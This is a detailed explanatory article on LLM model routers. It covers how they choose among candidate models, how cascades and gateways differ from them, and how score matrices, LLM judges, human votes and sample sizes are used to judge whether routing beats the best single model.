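# Model Routers: Using Evaluation Results to Choose an AI Model for Each Request, and What Can Go Wrong

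## What a model router does and how it is judged

A model router is software that chooses which of several AI models will answer each request. A request from a person or program might be a question, a document to summarise or a bug to fix, and it includes any earlier conversation sent with it. The models the router can choose from are its candidate pool. Most are large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and they differ widely in price, speed and skill. A company with a help desk might use a small model for questions about opening hours and an expensive one for contract disputes. The router makes this choice automatically, usually using a prediction based on how each model did on earlier tasks.

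*Doing More with Less*, a June 2026 survey by Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, treats this job as an optimisation problem. For a request q, each model M has an expected score s(q, M) and a cost C(q, M). The router picks the model with the highest score among those whose cost stays within a budget B. In a second version, it picks the model with the highest s(q, M) − λC(q, M), where λ is the amount of quality the operator will give up to save one unit of cost. Suppose a large model has an expected score of 0.90 and costs 10 US cents, while a small one has an expected score of 0.80 and costs 1 cent. If λ is 0.02 for each cent, the large model's result is 0.70 and the small one's is 0.78, so the router picks the small one. If λ is 0.005, the results are 0.85 and 0.795, so it picks the large one.

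A router is separate from the models it chooses between. It is easy to confuse with a "mixture of experts", a design in which a gate inside one neural network switches parts of that network on and off. The gate and the parts are trained together, and the set of parts stays fixed after training. A router can choose between rival companies' products and take price or an outage into account, and its candidate models can be added or removed overnight.

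### Three purposes

Operators use routers to get better answers, to get answers of similar quality for less money, and to handle risky requests. People often use evidence that routers serve one of these purposes to argue that they serve another, which causes much confusion.

When models have different strengths, a router can give better answers than any single model in its pool. IBM Research's *An air traffic controller for LLMs* describes a 2024 example in which IBM's router, choosing among 11 models, outperformed each of them on RouterBench, a test suite for routers. It did slightly better than GPT-4, then the strongest of the 11, and saved 5 cents per query.

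Most routers, though, are meant to cut costs. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, released one called Auto Router in October 2026. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that on Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate is ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. That may be an excellent bargain for drafting routine emails, but it isn't evidence that routing maintains or improves the quality of answers.

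A router can also choose a model based on risk. In a safety fallback, a classifier flags a request as dangerous and the system sends it to another model, even if that model is worse at the task. An operator cannot tell whether such a system works from its average quality or cost.

The router's purpose also determines which measurements are useful. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) studied routers that choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. They measured how much of the quality gap a router recovers, where 0 means it does no better than the weak model and 1 means it matches the strong one. They point out that a router that sends every request to the strong model scores 1 but saves no money. So they also measured what share of requests must go to the strong model to recover a given part of the gap. In their illustration, the router recovered half the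 gap by sending about 37% of requests to GPT-4, about 13 percentage points fewer than the 50% needed when choosing at random.

### Choosing before an answer, or after one

The routers described so far choose a model before any model has answered. A cascade instead tries a cheap model first, checks the answer, and passes the request to a stronger model if the answer looks poor.

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes an early cascade for commercial language models. In one example, the task was to read a financial headline and say which way the price of gold was moving. GPT-J, a very cheap model, answered first. A small scoring model then rated the answer's reliability from 0 to 1, and the cascade accepted any answer that scored above 0.96. Otherwise the headline went to a second model, J1-L, whose answer was accepted if it scored above 0.37. GPT-4 answered the remaining headlines.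 The cascade cost a fifth as much as using GPT-4 for every headline and was about 1.5 points more accurate.

People usually quote a more dramatic figure from the same work, a saving of up to 98%. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that the two results come from different operating points, or settings of the trade-off between quality and cost. The 98% applies when the cascade only has to match GPT-4 on those headlines. Matching the best model on the study's other two datasets saved 73% and 59%.

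A cascade has more information than a router because it can check an actual answer, while a router has only the request and the models' records. But a cascade also pays for answers it discards, and the user waits for them. Suppose the small model costs 1 cent per request, the large one costs 10 cents, and checking is free. If half the requests go on to the large model, the average cost is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 cents. If nine in ten do, the average is 10 cents, the same as using the large model from the start, and the wait is longer. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) objects to cascades because each escalation needs a complete run of the large model, so savings shrink when the small one often fails.

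Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, found that production systems often combine the two designs, for example by using a classifier to choose the starting model and a threshold rule to decide whether to escalate. Some systems instead run several models on every request and keep the best answer. Varangot-Reille and colleagues exclude this approach from their definition of routing because it puts performance ahead of cost.

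Gateways are also different from routers. A gateway gives a company's programs a single connection to many AI models, and often a single bill. Many gateways also "route" requests by spreading traffic across servers or switching to a backup when a provider goes down. This is load balancing, which keeps a service running but doesn't consider which model suits the request. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, wrote that routing in the open-source Envoy AI Gateway seemed to him to concern availability more than cost or model choice. Other gateways do both jobs, so a buyer can learn little from the word "routing" on a product page. The buyer can ask whether two different requests, sent at the same moment with every server healthy, could go to different models because of what they contain.

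### Where the idea came from

The problem underlying model routing is about fifty years old. In *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a 1975 Purdue University technical report published in 1976, Rice considered how to choose among algorithms that can solve the same kind of problem when none is best on every instance. He proposed looking for a mapping from a problem's features to the algorithm that will perform best on it. According to *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012), he also asked whether a best mapping exists, whether it is unique, what properties identify it, and how to compute it.

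A research field grew from this, with systems such as SATzilla, which picks a solver for each logic puzzle it receives. Model routing is Rice's problem with a prompt (the text a model receives) in place of the puzzle and a language model in place of the solver. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026), in *Routeability Before Routing*, make this connection and call it useful but incomplete. The features and performance records in the older field tend to stay fixed, whereas pools of language models change, and the models' scores are often so coarse that many tie for first place on the same prompt.

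Routers for language models arrived in 2023, when some models cost far more to use than others. In March of that year, Chen and colleagues found that processing ten million tokens of input (a token is a word or piece of a word) cost $30 with GPT-4 and 20 cents with GPT-J. Their cascade appeared in May. *Tryage* (2023), which appeared in August, describes an imaginary router with access to every model's result on every prompt. Such a router is impractical, as the paper notes, but it remains the standard researchers use to measure real routers.

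The router in *Hybrid LLM* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2024) needs no trial answer. It predicts whether a small model's response will be about as good as a large one's, then calls only one of them. It made up to 40% fewer calls to the large model with no drop in quality on an automatic measure. Two months later, Ong and colleagues trained routers largely on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and cut costs by more than half on some benchmarks. IBM's researchers trained theirs on published benchmark results, reasoning that a model's record on similar tasks predicts how it will do on the next one.

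Model routing was specialist work until August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed they were getting a single model.

### Five prompts and three models

To judge a router's choices, an evaluator needs to know how the other models would have done on the same prompts. This is usually recorded in a score matrix, a table of each model's score on each test prompt, with one row per prompt and one column per model. The small example below uses 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

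| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Model A has the highest average, so it is the best single model. Using A for every request scores 60% and requires no router at all, which makes it the baseline a router has to beat. (In a proper test, Lu and colleagues pick the best single model on one set of prompts and score it on another, so that it gets no credit for luck.)

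The oracle is an imaginary router that always picks a model that answers correctly, if there is one. It can use A for prompts 1, 2 and 3 and B for prompt 4, but all three models fail prompt 5, so it scores 80%. Its lead over the best single model, here 20 points, is called the headroom. This is the most that any router choosing among these answers can gain over that model.

All of the headroom comes from prompt 4. A router that correctly sends prompt 4 to B but wrongly sends prompt 1 to C gains one answer and loses another, so it still scores 60%. *RACER* (2026) uses the term misrouting for the choice of a model that is not among those with a correct answer. Here, one avoidable misrouting cancels the whole benefit, and a second, such as sending prompt 3 to B, would lower the score to 40%, well below the 60% achieved without a router. As the best single model improves, a router has fewer chances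 to gain correct answers and more chances to lose them.

The results in the same table are more encouraging if the goal is to save money. A and C are both right on prompt 2, so they belong to its tied-best set, the models that share the top score on a prompt. On prompt 5, all three models tie at zero. If A costs 10 cents a request and C costs 1 cent, using A for all five prompts costs 50 cents. Sending prompts 2 and 5 to C lowers the cost by 36%, to 32 cents. The score stays at 60%, so the router captures none of the headroom.

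Real score matrices contain rows like prompt 4. On the gold headlines, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 was wrong and a given cheaper model right in up to about 6% of cases. On COQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, they found that GPT-3 was right and GPT-4 wrong on 13% of items. None of that 13% counts as headroom, because GPT-3 was the best single model on COQA, and always using it would already get those items right.

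An oracle's score can also overstate the pool's ability. Language models give varying answers to the same prompt, and an oracle that picks winners afterwards counts lucky guesses as well as real skill. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026), which deals with choosing between ways of running one model, guards against this by sampling every option twice and counting it only if it is right both times. In the example, if B merely guessed well on prompt 4, the 20 points would disappear on a second run.

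Real routers have trouble achieving the gains that routing could offer. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) reports that LLMRouterBench, a large comparison from 2026, showed that several sophisticated routers do not consistently beat simple baselines.

### Who runs routers in late 2026

Routing is now an ordinary commercial product. OpenAI brought it to a mass audience with GPT-5, although it said at the launch that it planned to merge the fast and reasoning models into one. Coding tools have adopted routing too, because programming agents use many tokens and, by Gergely's estimate, a state-of-the-art model can easily cost 10 to 20 times as much as an average one. GitHub Copilot can choose a model automatically, and the start-up Factory sells a router that picks a model for each session. *Cursor Router* (Mazi, 2026) describes the router from the code editor Cursor.

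Gateways such as OpenRouter, Vercel and LiteLLM offer automatic model selection alongside their ordinary gateway functions. OpenRouter's uses technology from Not Diamond, a routing specialist, so the company that chooses the model may be neither the one the customer pays nor the one that built the model. The large cloud and data platforms are also in the market. Frontier's *Rent the Models. Own the Rules* (2026), a guide with 56 profiles of routers and gateways, mentions Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud, IBM and Databricks. The savings on offer are smaller than in 2023, when Chen and colleagues reached 98% on headlines about gold. Factory now claims 20–25% and Not Diamond around 30%.

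## Collecting evaluation results for the candidate models

To fill a score matrix, an evaluator sends every test prompt to every candidate model, saves the answers and grades each one. With 5,000 prompts and 8 models, that makes 40,000 answers. Generating them at 3 cents each would cost $1,200, and grading them by hand at two minutes each would take more than 1,300 hours.

Some researchers publish finished matrices, such as RouterBench, the test suite on which IBM's router slightly outperformed GPT-4. According to *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026), RouterBench holds 405,467 answers from 11 models, each with a quality score and a cost in dollars. SPROUT, released with the router *CARROT* (2025), covers 44,241 prompts and 13 models, according to *Causal LLM Routing* (2025). These matrices are useful for research, but RouterBench's candidates include GPT-4 and Claude 2, and few operators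 still choose between those.

A matrix can also have gaps. In *LLMRouterBench* (2026), GPT-5-Chat has no score on one test of tool use because it cannot call tools. An evaluator should leave such a cell blank and note the reason, since a zero would look like a failed attempt.

The scores themselves come from four main sources.

| Source | What it measures | Main cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
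| Benchmark with an answer key | Whether an answer matches a known correct one | Running the models; published results are free | Marks down correct answers in the wrong format; questions may not resemble real requests |
| Another model as grader | The grader's estimate of quality | An extra model call for each answer | Favours certain styles, and may be less accurate on some models than others |
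| Human votes | Which of two answers people prefer | People's time | Reflects taste as well as quality; few votes for any one prompt |
| Live use | What users did after getting an answer | Little beyond logging | No result for the models that the router didn't choose |

### Benchmarks with answer keys

Multiple-choice questions and arithmetic can be graded with an answer key, and code can be graded with tests. This grading is cheap and repeatable, and many results are already public. Most benchmark reports give only each model's average score, but Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets*, used the results on individual questions to build IBM's router.

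One router uses the results of 18 open models on 29 datasets from HELM, Stanford's collection of language-model tests. The router converts a new prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the five most similar prompts in the benchmark data. It uses each model's results on those five to predict how well that model will do on the new prompt.

To test the router on unfamiliar tasks, the researchers held out one dataset at a time, trained the router on the other 28, and had it pick one model for the whole held-out dataset. Its picks averaged 69.4% accuracy. Llama 2 70B, the best single model, averaged 68.8%, and picking the best model for every dataset would have averaged 77.3%. The router therefore gained 0.6 points over Llama 2 70B, out of a possible 8.5.

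The predictions were the weak point, because they were right only 59% of the time on new tasks. Two versions of the router that treated these predictions as correct did worse than Llama 2 70B. The successful version also estimated how accurate its predictions were on the new task, and it defaulted to Llama 2 70B unless the estimated probability that another model would do better was above 60%.

Adding a few graded examples from the new task to the training data (5% of its prompts, up to 50) raised prediction accuracy to 65%. With 2 to 40 such examples, a router using only models of 13 billion parameters or fewer matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama. This is a reason for operators who start from public results to add a few dozen graded requests of their own.

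Grading against an answer key can also produce errors, often because of an answer's format. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, ran four Gemma 4 models on 51,689 prompts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they limited answers to 256 tokens, which cut off 65% of them. Their grading program found no answer letter in 12.4% of the smallest model's responses and 5.4% of the largest's. They left these responses out, which may overstate the smallest model's accuracy, but counting them as wrong would penalise it more than the largest. They recommend a limit that cuts off fewer than 5% of answers. Models may also have been trained on public test questions, which no answer key can correct for.

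### Answers graded by another model

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so evaluators often use another model to grade the answers. The grader may be a general language model with written instructions (usually called an LLM judge) or a reward model, which developers train on human preferences to give each answer a numerical score.

Amazon used a reward model to build Intelligent Prompt Routing, a feature of its Bedrock cloud service. *IPR* (Feng, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 1.5 million prompts, 61% of them from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The candidates were 11 models from the Claude, Llama and Nova families. Within each family, every model answered the same prompts. The reward model scored each answer, because human grading would have cost too much at this scale.

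From these scores, the router learned to predict the score each model's answer to a new prompt would get, by combining an embedding of the prompt with a learned embedding of the model. The customer sets a tolerance τ between 0 and 1, and the router uses the cheapest model whose predicted score is at least (1 − τ) times the highest one. For example, suppose the router predicts 0.80 for Claude Sonnet and 0.74 for the cheaper Claude Haiku. With a tolerance of 0.1, the minimum score is 0.72, so Haiku gets the request. With a tolerance of 0.05, the minimum is 0.76, so Sonnet gets it.

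In the Claude family, the router cut costs by 43.9% while matching the average quality of the strongest model. By the same standard, it saved 25.5% for Nova and under 8% for Llama. The router also did worse on unfamiliar requests, much as IBM's had. On two test sets unlike its training data, the Claude router's overall score for trading quality against cost fell from 0.799 to 0.523, close to the score of about 0.5 for choosing at random.

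"Quality" in these results means the reward model's score, in both training and testing. Feng and colleagues report that the reward model ranked models the same way as human annotators 85% of the time. They also had people rate 8,055 answers to 895 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer, and the ratings put the main pairs of models in the expected order. The annotators lacked the expertise to assess code, so this check did not cover coding, one of the main uses of routers today.

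A grader's errors distort comparisons even when it treats every model alike. Suppose a judge passes a share q₁ of correct answers and fails a share q₀ of wrong ones. A model whose true accuracy is θ will then get a pass rate of

θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Under that judge, a model that is right 82% of the time scores 79.2% and one that is right 78% of the time scores 76.8%, so the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4. An evaluator who has people grade a sample of the answers can estimate the judge's two pass rates and use them to estimate each model's true accuracy from its score.

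This correction can backfire if the judge is more accurate on one model's answers than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) scores judges by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. When the same error rates were used for both models, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Evaluating models for a router therefore requires some human-graded answers from every candidate.

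Garg and Sagtani found large errors of this kind in routing data. On MMLU, their judge scored the four models 11 to 24 points lower than the answer key did, and it marked down the largest model most. Cut-off answers were part of the reason. The gain from the smallest model to the largest was 15.9 points by the judge's scores, but 28.9 by the answer key. A router trained on the judge's scores would therefore use the largest model too little. On MedQA, a medical exam, the judge overstated the gain by about 10 points because it passed confident, well-written answers that ended in the wrong choice.

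Judges also react to irrelevant cues. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that such cues reversed 35% of correct verdicts by GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add error that ordinary error bars leave out. Grading more prompts with the same judge and instructions doesn't remove this error.

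A router might learn its judge's preferences instead of which model is better. In *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), researchers checked for this by training routers with one judge and testing them with another from a different model family. The routing methods kept the same ranking, so using the same judge for training and testing did not explain the gains in that case.

### Human votes

When a question has no answer key, people can compare the models' answers. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on such comparisons, supplied data for Ong and colleagues' routers. The site is now called Arena and has its own router, Max. Arena's *Introducing Max* reports that Max was built using more than 5 million votes and ranked first on Arena's leaderboard with a score of 1500.

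The leaderboard ranks models by the same kind of vote that Max was trained on, so this result shows that Max is good at choosing answers Arena's users like. They may like an answer for its tone or layout, and they can't always tell whether it is true. Arena, called LMArena until recently, describes preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex".

The gains can also be small. Arena's *Multimodal Max* reports that a later version of Max beat the best single model by 3 points on questions about images. On the usual Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings, a 3-point lead means winning about 50.4% of the time. Max's larger advantage was that it responded more than 20 seconds sooner.

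Votes fill a matrix slowly because each covers only two models on one prompt, and many comparisons end in a tie. Human raters in Amazon's check rated Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet equally on 53% of prompts. Those ties still help an operator who wants to save money, because people rated the cheaper model just as highly on those prompts.

### Outcomes from live use

Companies with many users, such as Cursor, can also learn from what users do after getting an answer, such as whether a programmer keeps or deletes the code, or whether a customer closes a support ticket or opens another. The requests are real and logging them is inexpensive. But a user may accept a wrong answer without noticing, or stop asking because the answers don't help.

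Feedback from a live router is also selective, because the logs contain a result only for the model chosen for each request. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 95% of easy requests and 70% of hard ones, while a weak model succeeds on 90% and 40%. If the router sends every hard request to the strong model and every easy one to the weak model, the logs show a 70% success rate for the strong model and 90% for the weak one. A new router trained on those averages would choose the weak model. *Causal LLM Routing* proposes a way to train routers on such observational data, but its experiments used RouterBench and SPROUT instead of a live product's logs.

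### How many prompts are enough

Suppose Model A scores 82% and Model B scores 78%, each on 100 prompts of one type. The standard error of a score p on n prompts, which is the typical size of its chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the two models answered separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18/100 + 0.78 × 0.22/100) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points.

The 4-point lead is smaller than this, so A's higher rank may be chance. A common standard is a lead of at least two standard errors. A 4-point lead meets it only if the standard error falls to 2 points, which takes about 800 prompts for each model.

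Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because neither model can get an easier set. Only the prompts where their results differ affect the gap. If A alone is right on 10% of prompts and B alone on 6%, the variance of the difference for each prompt is 0.10 + 0.06 − 0.04² ≈ 0.16. This is half the 0.32 for separate sets, so about 400 shared prompts are enough. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs and found that the variance for two models on the same questions is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the score. For a score of 80%, this is also 0.16.

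Even 400 prompts may be too few. If A's true lead is exactly 4 points, a test of that size will show a lead of at least two standard errors only about half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a lead with a chosen probability. To detect this one 80% of the time, the evaluator needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.16/0.04² ≈ 784 shared prompts.

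Some of the noise comes from the models themselves. *evalci* (2026) warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces this noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that the smallest gap an evaluator can detect is about 11 points when treating the two models' results as separate samples. It falls to 8 points when comparing the results problem by problem, and to 2 to 4 points when also averaging repeated answers.

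Related prompts provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test is about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. Including several turns from one conversation can cause the same problem.

All this is harder for a router because the evaluator has to find out which model is better at each type of request. If 800 shared prompts are divided evenly into 20 categories, each has only 40, and the standard error of the gap between two models rises from 1.4 points to 6.3. Having 400 prompts per category would take 8,000 in total. Even if two models are equally good at everything, 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold will produce one false winner on average. Adding more candidates makes a lucky top score even more likely.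 IBM's rule of keeping the best single model unless the evidence for another is strong enough offers some protection.

### Choosing which prompts to label

When experts must write the correct answers, an evaluator can save money by choosing prompts carefully. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called Select-LLM.

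First, every model answers every prompt, and each model starts with the same probability of being the best. Select-LLM then looks for the prompt on which the leading contenders disagree most. In mathematical terms, it picks the prompt q with the lowest value of

Σⱼ Σₖ PⱼPₖ s(fⱼ(q), fₖ(q)),

where Pⱼ is the current probability that model j is the best and s measures how similar two models' answers are. If the contenders all give the same answer, a label can't separate them. An expert supplies the correct answer for the chosen prompt, models whose answers resemble it gain probability, and the process repeats until the budget runs out.

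The researchers tested Select-LLM on 23 datasets with published answers from 156 models. To identify the best model every time, Select-LLM needed fewer labels than the strongest competing method on every dataset. The reduction ranged from 14.9% on Russian-to-English translation to 81.8% on a news-summary task. On six datasets, a simpler rule that also favours disagreement performed better early on.

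Select-LLM reduces the number of labels needed, but not the number of model calls, because every model must first answer every prompt. It also finds the one best model for a whole set of prompts, which a router can use as a baseline but not to choose a model for each request. The tests used reliable reference answers, so it is unclear how well the method works with a biased judge or conflicting votes. Because the method selects prompts on which the models disagree, the models' average scores on those prompts are a poor estimate of their accuracy on ordinary ones.

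### What to record with each score

A score describes a model under particular conditions, and an evaluator who doesn't record them can't safely combine it with others. Each entry needs:

- The exact model version and the test date, because models and their names change. Garg and Sagtani give each model's full identifier and the day they downloaded it, April 21, 2026.
- The settings, including the token limit, the amount of reasoning and the temperature, which controls randomness. *LLM Router* (2026) describes tests with up to 128,000 tokens and the highest available reasoning effort. Garg and Sagtani switched reasoning off and allowed as few as 256 tokens. Results from two such set-ups belong in separate columns, even for the same model.
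- The tools the model could use, such as web search or a program for running code.
- The prompt template, meaning the fixed instructions around each question. Shnitzer and colleagues count one model with two prompting methods as two models.
- The grader, with its version, its instructions and its error rate on each candidate's answers.

Cost and response time belong in the results too, with the date of the price list. Feng and colleagues used Amazon's prices from March 19, 2025. It is also useful to keep the models' answers. *MultiTurnRoute* could switch judges by regrading saved answers, without running any of the models again.

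## Checking whether routing can beat the best single model

A finished score matrix can show whether a router is worth building before anyone trains one. The check uses four numbers: the headroom, the size of the tied-best sets, a router's regret, and the share of the headroom that a simple router recovers.

### Four numbers from the score matrix

Let Y(i, k) be the score of model k on prompt i, with N test prompts in all, and let b be the best single model, chosen on separate training prompts. The headroom, which is the oracle's lead over b, is

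headroom = (1/N) Σᵢ [maxₖ Y(i, k) − Y(i, b)].

The tied-best set for prompt i, meaning the models that share its top score, is

Tᵢ = {k : Y(i, k) = maxⱼ Y(i, j)}.

A router's regret on a prompt is the score it lost by not choosing one of those models. If the router chooses model r(i), then

regretᵢ = maxₖ Y(i, k) − Y(i, r(i)).

The share of headroom recovered, also called gap closure, compares the average regret with the headroom:

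gap closure = 1 − (average regret ÷ headroom).

A router with a gap closure of 1 matches the oracle, and one with 0 matches the best single model. A negative value means the operator would get better answers without the router.

In the earlier example of five prompts and three models, the tied-best sets have 2, 2, 1, 1 and 3 members, and the headroom is 0.2. The router that sent prompt 4 to B but prompt 1 to C had a regret of 1 on prompt 1 and 0 on the others. Its average regret is therefore 0.2, and its gap closure is 0. If it also sent prompt 3 to B, its average regret would rise to 0.4 and its gap closure would fall to −1.

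Regret is a fairer measure than how often a router picks the winner. If 30 models tie for best on a prompt and the evaluator labels one of them the winner at random, a router that always picks one of the 30 has zero regret but matches the label only one time in 30 on average.

### Similar headroom, different results

Lu and colleagues turned these measures into the Routeability Audit Protocol, a set of checks to run on a score matrix before comparing routers. They applied it to 66 models and four benchmarks: Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and IFEval (following precise instructions). Their simple router predicted each model's score from a prompt's embeddings and chose the model with the highest predicted score. They repeated the test with 30 random splits of the prompts into training and test sets.

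| Benchmark | Best single model's score | Headroom | Share of models tied for best on a typical prompt | Prompts with only one best model | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 72.2% | 20.0 points | 36% | 8.4% | 8% |
| GPQA | 80.3% | 19.3 points | 55% | 1.1% | −14% |
| MMLU-Pro | 90.3% | 9.1 points | 76% | 0.8% | −15% |
| IFEval | 95.1% | 4.5 points | 88% | 0.0% | −32% |

Omni-MATH and GPQA have almost the same headroom, but the router beat the best single model only on Omni-MATH. On the other three benchmarks, using it was worse than using no router.

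Ties help to explain this. GPQA answers are either right or wrong, and on a typical question 36 of the 66 models share the top score. From that result, a router can learn which models to avoid, but not which of the 36 is best. Only about five of the 446 questions have a single best model. Omni-MATH has five score levels, so its questions separate the models more often. IFEval also has five levels, but they don't help because the test is so easy that most models get the top score on most prompts.

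Guessing may also inflate the headroom on GPQA, where each question has four options. If 20 models guess independently, at least one will be right 99.7% of the time. The oracle gets credit for that answer, but no router can learn which model will guess correctly.

Lu and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effects of ties and coarse scoring from the effect of which models are in the pool with their data. They also tested routers that could fall back on the best single model when uncertain, but none reliably beat that model. These routers had lower regret than the simple router on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, but higher regret on Omni-MATH.

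### Positive results that did not hold up

Even the 8% on Omni-MATH is uncertain. The 30 test sets overlapped because they all came from the same prompts, so treating them as 30 separate experiments made the results look more consistent than they were. Lu and colleagues reanalysed their main results prompt by prompt, corrected for the number of comparisons, and revised several of their claims:

- On Omni-MATH, the router's lead over the best single model was about 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.5. After the correction, the p-value was 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They downgraded the claim that the router was better.
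- On MMLU-Pro, compressing the embeddings to 64 numbers had appeared to help. The gain shrank to 0.2 points, with an interval that included zero, and they withdrew the finding.
- On IFEval, a method called a random forest had appeared to beat the simple router. The result changed with the software set-up, so they no longer count it as a positive finding.

One related method, ExtraTrees, still beat the simple router by 1.6 points on IFEval, but that doesn't show that it beats the best single model. On Omni-MATH, grouping similar prompts scored 1.6 points higher than a rule that ignored the groups, but the gain disappeared when partly correct answers counted as wrong. None of the headline results passed a further correction for the overlapping test sets.

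The headroom also needs an error bar. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) show in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* that the usual interval is unreliable when an evaluator picks the best single model and measures the headroom on the same prompts. They instead compute separate intervals for the oracle's accuracy and each model's accuracy. The lowest plausible headroom is the oracle's lower bound minus the highest upper bound among the models. For eight small models on 300 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, the measured headroom was 9.7 points. The usual 95% interval was 6.6 to 13.6 points, and theirs was 1.6 to 18.1.

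### How much of the headroom is luck

Lucky guesses can raise an oracle's score considerably. Suppose ten models each have a 10% chance of getting a certain prompt right. A router also has a 10% chance, whichever model it picks. But if the models' results are independent, at least one will be right 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the time, so the oracle's expected score on that prompt is about 65%.

More generally, let p(i, k) be the probability that model k answers prompt i correctly. The most a router can expect to score on that prompt is maxₖ p(i, k). If the models' results are independent, the oracle's expected score is

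1 − Πₖ (1 − p(i, k)).

*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) estimated the difference using 30 saved answers per prompt from each of 11 open models. The estimates were 0.4 points on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), 3.5 on MATH-500 and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA).

Luck rarely explains all of the oracle's lead. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers from each model and counted a model as correct only if most of its answers were right. This lowered the oracle's score from 82.7% to 81.7%, leaving about 93% of its lead over the best router.

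A few points gained by luck matter more when the headroom is small, as it can be with the latest models. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), a November follow-up using current reasoning models, Chen found that a router choosing one model per prompt could gain at most 1.27 points.

A model's scores can change between runs even with deliberate randomness switched off. For *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) ran 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 294 questions twice in August 2026, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. Of the 4,116 scores, 5.4% changed between runs. Ten reasonable ways of scoring the results put five different models on top, so the best single model was also hard to identify.

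### Leading routers perform alike

*LLMRouterBench* tested routers on a larger scale, with 33 models, 21 datasets and 391,645 scored answers. It splits the models into two candidate pools, one with 20 open models of about 7 billion parameters and the other with 13 flagship models from 2025, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

The results confirm that models have different strengths. GPT-5 had the highest average score of the flagship models, 66.0%, but it solved only 16.7% of the software problems in SWE-Bench, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35.3%.

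Routers made limited use of these differences. Among the small models, the best single model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 68.0% and the oracle 91.6%. The four leading routers scored between 70.3% and 71.9%, so the best closed about a sixth of the gap between Qwen3-8B and the oracle. A fifth router, RouterDC, scored 61.3%, well below Qwen3-8B. Choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight would have scored 73.1%, higher than any router. The routers' gains may therefore come mostly from distinguishing broad subjects such as mathematics and code.

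The flagship pool gave similar results. The best router averaged 68.6%, against 66.0% for GPT-5 and 85.7% for the oracle. Two well-known designs, Hybrid LLM and FrugalGPT, averaged less than 60%. OpenRouter's commercial router averaged 49.7% on the nine datasets where it had a score, against 65.6% for GPT-5 on the same nine. OpenRouter used its own pool of models, which customers could not change, but that pool included GPT-5.

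Routers did worst on prompts that few models could answer. For 410 prompts, or 12% of the small models' test set, at most three of the 20 models were right. Two leading routers, Avengers and EmbedLLM, answered 24.6% and 23.2% of these correctly. That is better than choosing a model at random, which would have been right at most 15% of the time, but the routers still usually failed to pick one of the few models that were right.

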